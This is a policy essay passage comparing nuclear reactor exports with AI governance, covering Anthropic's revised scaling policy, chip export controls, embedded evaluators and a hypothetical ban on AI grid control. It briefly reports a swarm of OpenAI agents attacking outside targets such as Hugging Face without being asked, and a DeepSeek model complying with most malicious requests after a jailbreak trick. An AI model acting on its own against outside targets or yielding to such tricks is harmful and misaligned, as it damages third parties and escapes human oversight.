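In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to seek at least 20 new 123 agreements and set a target of ten large reactors under construction in the United States by 2030. In October his administration announced a partnership with Westinghouse's owners to build at least $80 billion worth of reactors in the United States. If these are built, they could matter more for exports than the new agreements, because the loss of domestic orders weakened American vendors. In June 2025 the World Bank dropped its long-standing refusal to finance nuclear power, which may eventually give poorer countries an alternative to Russian loans.

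Very little of this has reached construction. In its February statement, Westinghouse counts six AP1000s in operation, five under contract and 14 under construction. The 14 are all in China, where Chinese companies build their own version of the design. Bulgaria and Ukraine have also chosen the AP1000, and the Czech Republic ordered two reactors from KHNP in June 2025. At the start of 2026, the only reactors a Western vendor was building abroad were still the two at Hinkley Point, which EDF began before the war.

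Fuel manufacturing recovered faster than reactor construction because Westinghouse had never stopped making fuel. It had a factory, engineers and a steady income from other reactters while it worked on the VVER designs, so it could afford to fix its 2012 mistakes. A mistake in a new reactor can bankrupt the vendor, as happened to Westinghouse in 2017, and the next chance to correct it may be ten years away.

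The next new Western-designed reactor to start up abroad after Hinkley Point may be a small, 300-megawatt one at Darlington, Ontario, designed by an American-Japanese company. Ontario approved it in May 2025 and hopes to have it running around 2030.

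## The parallel with AI: does leaving a field give up its standards?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some technologies, including nuclear power, were too dangerous to keep. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after Three Mile Island, he argued that certain systems are bound to have serious accidents however careful the staff are. The parts of such a system interact in ways nobody foresees, so several small failures can combine into one that the operators do not recognise in time. The system is also tightly coupled, so each event quickly causes the next and leaves little chance to step in. *Accidents, Normal*, his short article on the theory, puts nuclear plants near the extreme in both respects.

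Aircraft and chemical plants also score high on both, but Perrow thought society could tolerate them, because their accidents do less harm or because doing without them would cost too much. He recommended abandoning only nuclear power and nuclear weapons. CAIDA, an internet research centre in California, quotes a passage from the 1999 edition in which he says that elites built such systems and that they "can be changed or abandoned".

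The usual objection to leaving a field is that rivals will carry on and set the rules. Much of Perrow's case for abandoning reactors holds even if they do, because a reactor accident does most of its harm near the plant. A country that closes its reactors is therefore safer even if no other country follows. Italy removed the risk of a meltdown on its own soil, though it is still exposed to one in France. A country that stopped developing AI would get much less protection, because it would still be exposed to cyberattacks by systems that other countries had built. The conduct of the remaining developers, and any influence over them, therefore matter more in AI than in nuclear power.

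### Who makes the argument for AI

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has applied the argument to its own conduct. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the original version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*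 cites an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new commitments depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, but only while it believes it still has that lead. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it will match them, delaying development if necessary. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor, the situation that worries Anthropic. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fourth revision since February, still has an appendix on competitors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he prefers an open retreat to a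 silent one.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, applies the same reasoning to countries. The company argues that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI "will shape the rules and norms" for how others develop and use it. It therefore wants the United States and its allies to secure a 12-to-24-month lead over China. The American nuclear industry makes a very similar case for reactor exports. Anthropic also has a similar commercial interest, since it competes with the Chinese companies it wants to hold back.

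Anthropic has better evidence of a difference in safety than critics of Russian reactors do. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. An American government testing centre found that one model from China's DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, against 8 per cent for American models. But that test covered one kind of safeguard on a model from 2025. It also shows how Chinese companies behave, but gives little evidence of whether countries that bought their models would copy their standards.

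The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that allies would turn to rivals if the United States did not meet their demand for AI, and an executive order issued the same day set up an export programme. According to Leicht's *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, the order is meant to get American companies to sell chips and data centres, data pipelines, models, security measures and finished applications as a package. Leicht likens the package to a turnkey solution, because a buyer with little expertise can name the capability it wants.

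Leicht supports the programme and says openly that it aims to make countries depend on American AI before China has enough chips to compete. But he thinks buyers who want control over their own AI will resist a package designed to tie them in. The package also has no obvious counterpart to nuclear safeguards. It includes measures to protect AI systems from attack, but none of the listed items sets conditions on how the buyer tests or uses its AI.

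Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but few concern the reactor trade. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal with the technology's early years, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation, but not with competition between reactor exporters. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) comes closer with a plan modelled on Atoms for Peace. The leading democracies would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and together restrict the supply of essential inputs, such as chips, to countries that stayed outside. South Korea accepted a similar bargain in 1956.

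An essay published by CIRSD, an international affairs think tank, links the rules for nuclear technology to American technological dominance after 1945 and sees a parallel with AI today. But it also describes the United States as still the principal nuclear power in international politics, long after American companies had stopped winning many reactor orders, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that influence follows sales. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the whole comparison because AI, unlike nuclear technology, is useful for almost everything. That difference is a good reason not to copy nuclear institutions wholesale, but a supplier can have power over its customers in either field.

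### Selling chips to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and both supporters and opponents of these controls claim to be protecting American influence. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, makes the same argument as the reactor vendors. It says that a ban gives the Chinese market to Huawei and encourages programmers to write for Huawei's chips instead. The Trump administration has partly accepted this argument. In 2025 it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them, and in December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200 in return for a share of the revenue.

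Supporters of the controls reply that chips are China's main weakness. Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive and former White House official, told a Senate committee that month that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", meaning the chips that train and run AI models. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises American policy for shifting from trying to prevent anyone from misusing AI to trying to slow China down.

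If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, withholding should work better for chips than it did for reactors. Brazil could turn to West Germany when the United States would not sell it what it wanted, but a Chinese company that cannot buy American chips has few good alternatives. According to Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Nvidia's warning is about the longer run, and it has some basis, since Pakistan learned to make its own reactor fuel after Canada cut it off.

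However, neither policy currently does much for safety standards. The controls limit how many chips China gets, which gives Washington some power over how much AI China can build, and the sales bring in money. But neither requires Chinese developers to test their models before releasing them.

### Racing and coordination

Any competitor can make the argument that American companies cannot slow down because China would then set the rules. Chinese companies can say the same about the United States. Anthropic accepts part of this, warning in its May paper that in a neck-and-neck race companies would release models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It proposes a bigger American lead. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to slow down, and China will presumably try to close the gap.

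In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities count as a lead, how a slightly better model turns into military dominance, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. The reactor trade shows why these fair questions matter, since Russia has led the export market for years without gaining the power to write the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules alone.

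Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved some way towards the critics in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He proposed that each leading company give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei still wanted to restrict chip sales to China and to stop Chinese companies from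 stealing American models or training their own on the outputs of American ones.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times argued the opposite, that the plan would protect American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. Both objections have some basis in the plan, which would slow American companies while continuing to deny chips to Chinese ones.

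In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed the warning about a commercial race but asked why the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* calls for the United Nations to take charge of verification and for the countries most exposed to the risks to help set the standards.

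By November some coordination had begun. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that evaluators had started work at Anthropic, that a White House accord had recommended similar steps to other companies, and that the United States and China were setting up a hotline for reporting incidents. He now proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI can take over its own development, and slow progress at the frontier. He still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. These agreements were modest, and a hotline does not slow development. But they show that a company can propose restraint without leaving the field, and that its rivals may join in.

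Anthropic also thinks that talks with China are most likely to succeed while the United States is far ahead. Nuclear history gives this only limited support. American dominance won concessions from South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on the United States, but not from the Soviet Union. China's position is much more like the Soviet Union's than South Korea's. Hatz's review includes an account by Boudreaux and colleagues of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American superiority permanent, and that the NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other.

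### What ties a buyer to an AI supplier

A newcomer country would find it very hard to run a reactor without its supplier. According to the Wilson Center's *US Inaction Is Ceding the Global Nuclear Market to China and Russia*, the country would probably have to shut the reactor down if a coolant pump failed and the supplier refused to help. The article cites an emergency shutdown at Bushehr in 2021, after Iran had fallen behind on payments to Rosatom, but this example is less convincing because Iran blamed a technical fault. Even so, Ukraine will have needed 28 years to replace Russian fuel completely.

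Most businesses use AI through a hosted model, which runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The developer can cut off a customer within minutes, but the customer can often move to a rival within weeks, after adjusting and retesting its software. OpenAI began blocking users in China in July 2024, and Chinese companies immediately offered them free credits to switch. OpenAI could withhold its product far more easily than Rosatom can withhold fuel, but its Chinese customers could switch to other models. The threat of being cut off would be stronger where no other model was good enough for the job.

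An open-weight model ties users to its developer even less, because the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can then run the model without the developer's help. The developer can withhold later versions but cannot take back one it has published. Anthropic notes that users can also remove the safeguards. A government that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers therefore depends much less on Beijing than Turkey will on Moscow at Akkuyu.

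Chinese developers often publish capable models in this form. In May Anthropic cited estimates that put the best American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it called them uncertain. It also claimed that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed ones, and that Chinese developers were starting to keep their best models to themselves. If they do, foreign users will depend more on those developers.

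| | Reactor | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Data centre with imported chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful life | 60 years or more | As long as the developer offers it, often a year or two | Unlimited, but newer models soon overtake it | Several years before the chips are outdated |
| What the supplier can withhold | Fuel, parts and expertise | All access, at once | Later versions | New chips, repairs and software updates |
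| Time needed to change supplier | Years for fuel | Days to months | None, since the user already has the model | Long, because there are few makers |
| Conditions the supplier can enforce | Safeguards and consent rights, through its government | Terms of use, by watching how customers use the model | Hardly any | Export licence terms, mainly before delivery |

Imported chips are the closest thing in AI to reactor fuel. A data centre keeps running if the seller withdraws, but falls behind without new chips. Leicht thinks a country cannot buy independence because it will keep needing new chips and other people's models.

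Conditions of supply also differ. The developer of a hosted model can change its terms at any time and check whether customers follow them, which is more control than any reactor vendor has. But the company sets these terms itself, whereas a 123 agreement binds two governments. The conditions that governments have negotiated for AI often concern rivals. Leicht mentions that the American deal with the United Arab Emirates obliges the Emirates not to switch to Chinese technology. In 2009, by contrast, Washington used its position to get the same country to give up enrichment.

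A country whose companies stopped selling AI would therefore lose influence over customers much faster than a reactor exporter does. Westinghouse kept influence over its Korean licensee for decades, but an AI company that closed would have no customers left within a year or two. However, its influence over them would usually have been weaker to begin with.

### Setting an example

Anthropic's best evidence for staying in the field is the technical example it has set. GovAI says company safety frameworks such as the Responsible Scaling Policy served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company that had never built advanced models would probably have struggled to write a policy that other developers took seriously.

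Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in adopting those practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set an example from behind, though less effectively. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz responds that if a company can set an example from second place, racing for the lead isn't worth pushing everyone else to go faster.

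The policy's history supports Mowshowitz. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, when OpenAI had the strongest model, and other companies followed anyway. Anthropic had developed the idea with help from the research group now called METR, which tests AI models but does not sell them. Taking part in the field seems to have mattered, but leading it was not necessary.

Buyers can also set standards. Most of the leading developers of general-purpose AI models are American or Chinese, but the European Union has been able to impose legal duties on them because they want European customers. Finland did much the same when it insisted on Western-style containment buildings for its Soviet reactors.

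### Inspections and export rules

Nuclear suppliers and buyers work under binding rules that have no equivalent in AI. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) lists the main ones, from NPT safeguards to a UN Security Council resolution that places obligations on every member state. No treaty requires a country to let inspectors examine its AI models.

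Writing such a treaty would be difficult. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and count fuel assemblies, but *Lessons for AI governance from Atoms for Peace* points out that AI has no clear equivalent of weapons-grade material, and that nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced model is safe. Belfield is more hopeful because training the largest models takes huge, visible data centres and a steady supply of chips, and only five to ten companies matter. Inspectors could probably keep track of large training runs, but the finished model would be much harder to track. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in a common format, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

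The embedded evaluators are the closest equivalent AI has to nuclear inspectors. In one respect they should see more than the IAEA, because they have access to the company's daily work, while ordinary safeguards mostly cover what a government has declared. But they have that access because the company agreed to it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, who have legal authority.

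Export rules for knowledge have a gap in both fields. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, notes that nuclear export regulations do not cover publicly available information. This matters little for reactors, since a published description does not produce a fuel assembly. An open-weight model, however, is a finished product, so publishing it has the same effect as exporting it, and no licensing rule can reverse it.

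A country that left AI now might miss the chance to shape its international rules, most of which governments have yet to write. The United States could sell fewer reactors without missing that chance because it had already helped to write the nuclear rules. The NPT was in force when American reactor orders collapsed, and the main suppliers agreed their first guidelines in the 1970s, while American companies were still large exporters. A country that left AI might still have some influence, since Switzerland got a stricter nuclear safety rule onto the agenda without exporting any reactors. But the Swiss were working from an existing treaty, and they knew the subject well because they had reactors of their own.

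### A country that bans one use

A country is more likely to ban one dangerous use of AI than to give up AI altogether, which few governments are considering. Suppose it forbids AI systems to control its electricity grid without human approval, while its companies keep developing general-purpose models and selling them abroad. Perrow's reasoning would support the ban, because a grid is tightly coupled and one failed line can overload the next within seconds.

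Under the ban, the country could no longer set some conditions of supply. Its companies could not sell automatic grid controllers at home and would struggle to sell them abroad, because foreign buyers like to see a product working in the seller's own country. Bangladesh, for example, licensed Rooppur against a Russian reference plant. A foreign competitor would then write the contracts. But the country's AI companies could forbid customers anywhere to use their hosted models to run a grid, and cut off those who did. That would extend the ban abroad, at least to customers unwilling to switch to a rival or to an open-weight model.

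The country's biggest loss would be its ability to set a technical example, because engineers elsewhere would be the ones learning how these systems fail, and foreign regulators would go to those engineers for training. The country could keep some expertise by testing controllers on simulated grids and studying other countries' accidents. It would also set a different example by running a modern grid without automatic AI control, but this would persuade others only if its electricity stayed reliable and reasonably cheap.

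A country that left the field would keep its place in international bodies, and it might argue for strict rules more freely because it would have no domestic manufacturer to protect. The American position on the Swiss amendment shows how an existing industry can make a government less willing to support such rules.

| Route of influence | Country that bans AI control of its grid | Country whose reactor industry fails |
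|---|---|---|
| Conditions of supply | Lost for grid controllers, kept for other AI | Lost for most new plants, kept where old agreements and licences still apply |
| Withholding supplies | Kept for hosted models and any chips it makes | Kept for fuel, parts and services that it still sells |
| Technical example | Operating experience lost in one use | Construction skills lost across the industry, while the regulator still oversees existing plants |
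| International bodies | Seat kept, with no maker of grid controllers to protect | Seat kept, often with old plants to protect |

The two kinds of exit also affect rivals differently. When Westinghouse and Areva collapsed, customers still wanted plants and other vendors could supply them. A ban on AI control of the grid applies to foreign sellers as well, so no competitor gains the home market. The ban is also easier to reverse, because the country would still have its AI engineers and the income from their other products. It could probably lift the ban and have a controller ready for testing within a year or two. Western reactor builders lost suppliers and skilled workers over decades and have not yet fully replaced them.

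A ban does a country this little harm only if the forbidden use contributes little to the rest of its AI. Amodei's proposed limit on AI systems that build their own successors would do much more. Automated research could improve every model a company makes, so a country that limited it while others did not might fall behind in all of them and lose customers for its other products too. The objection that rivals will carry on is strongest here, and a government would have good reason to seek their agreement before accepting the limit.
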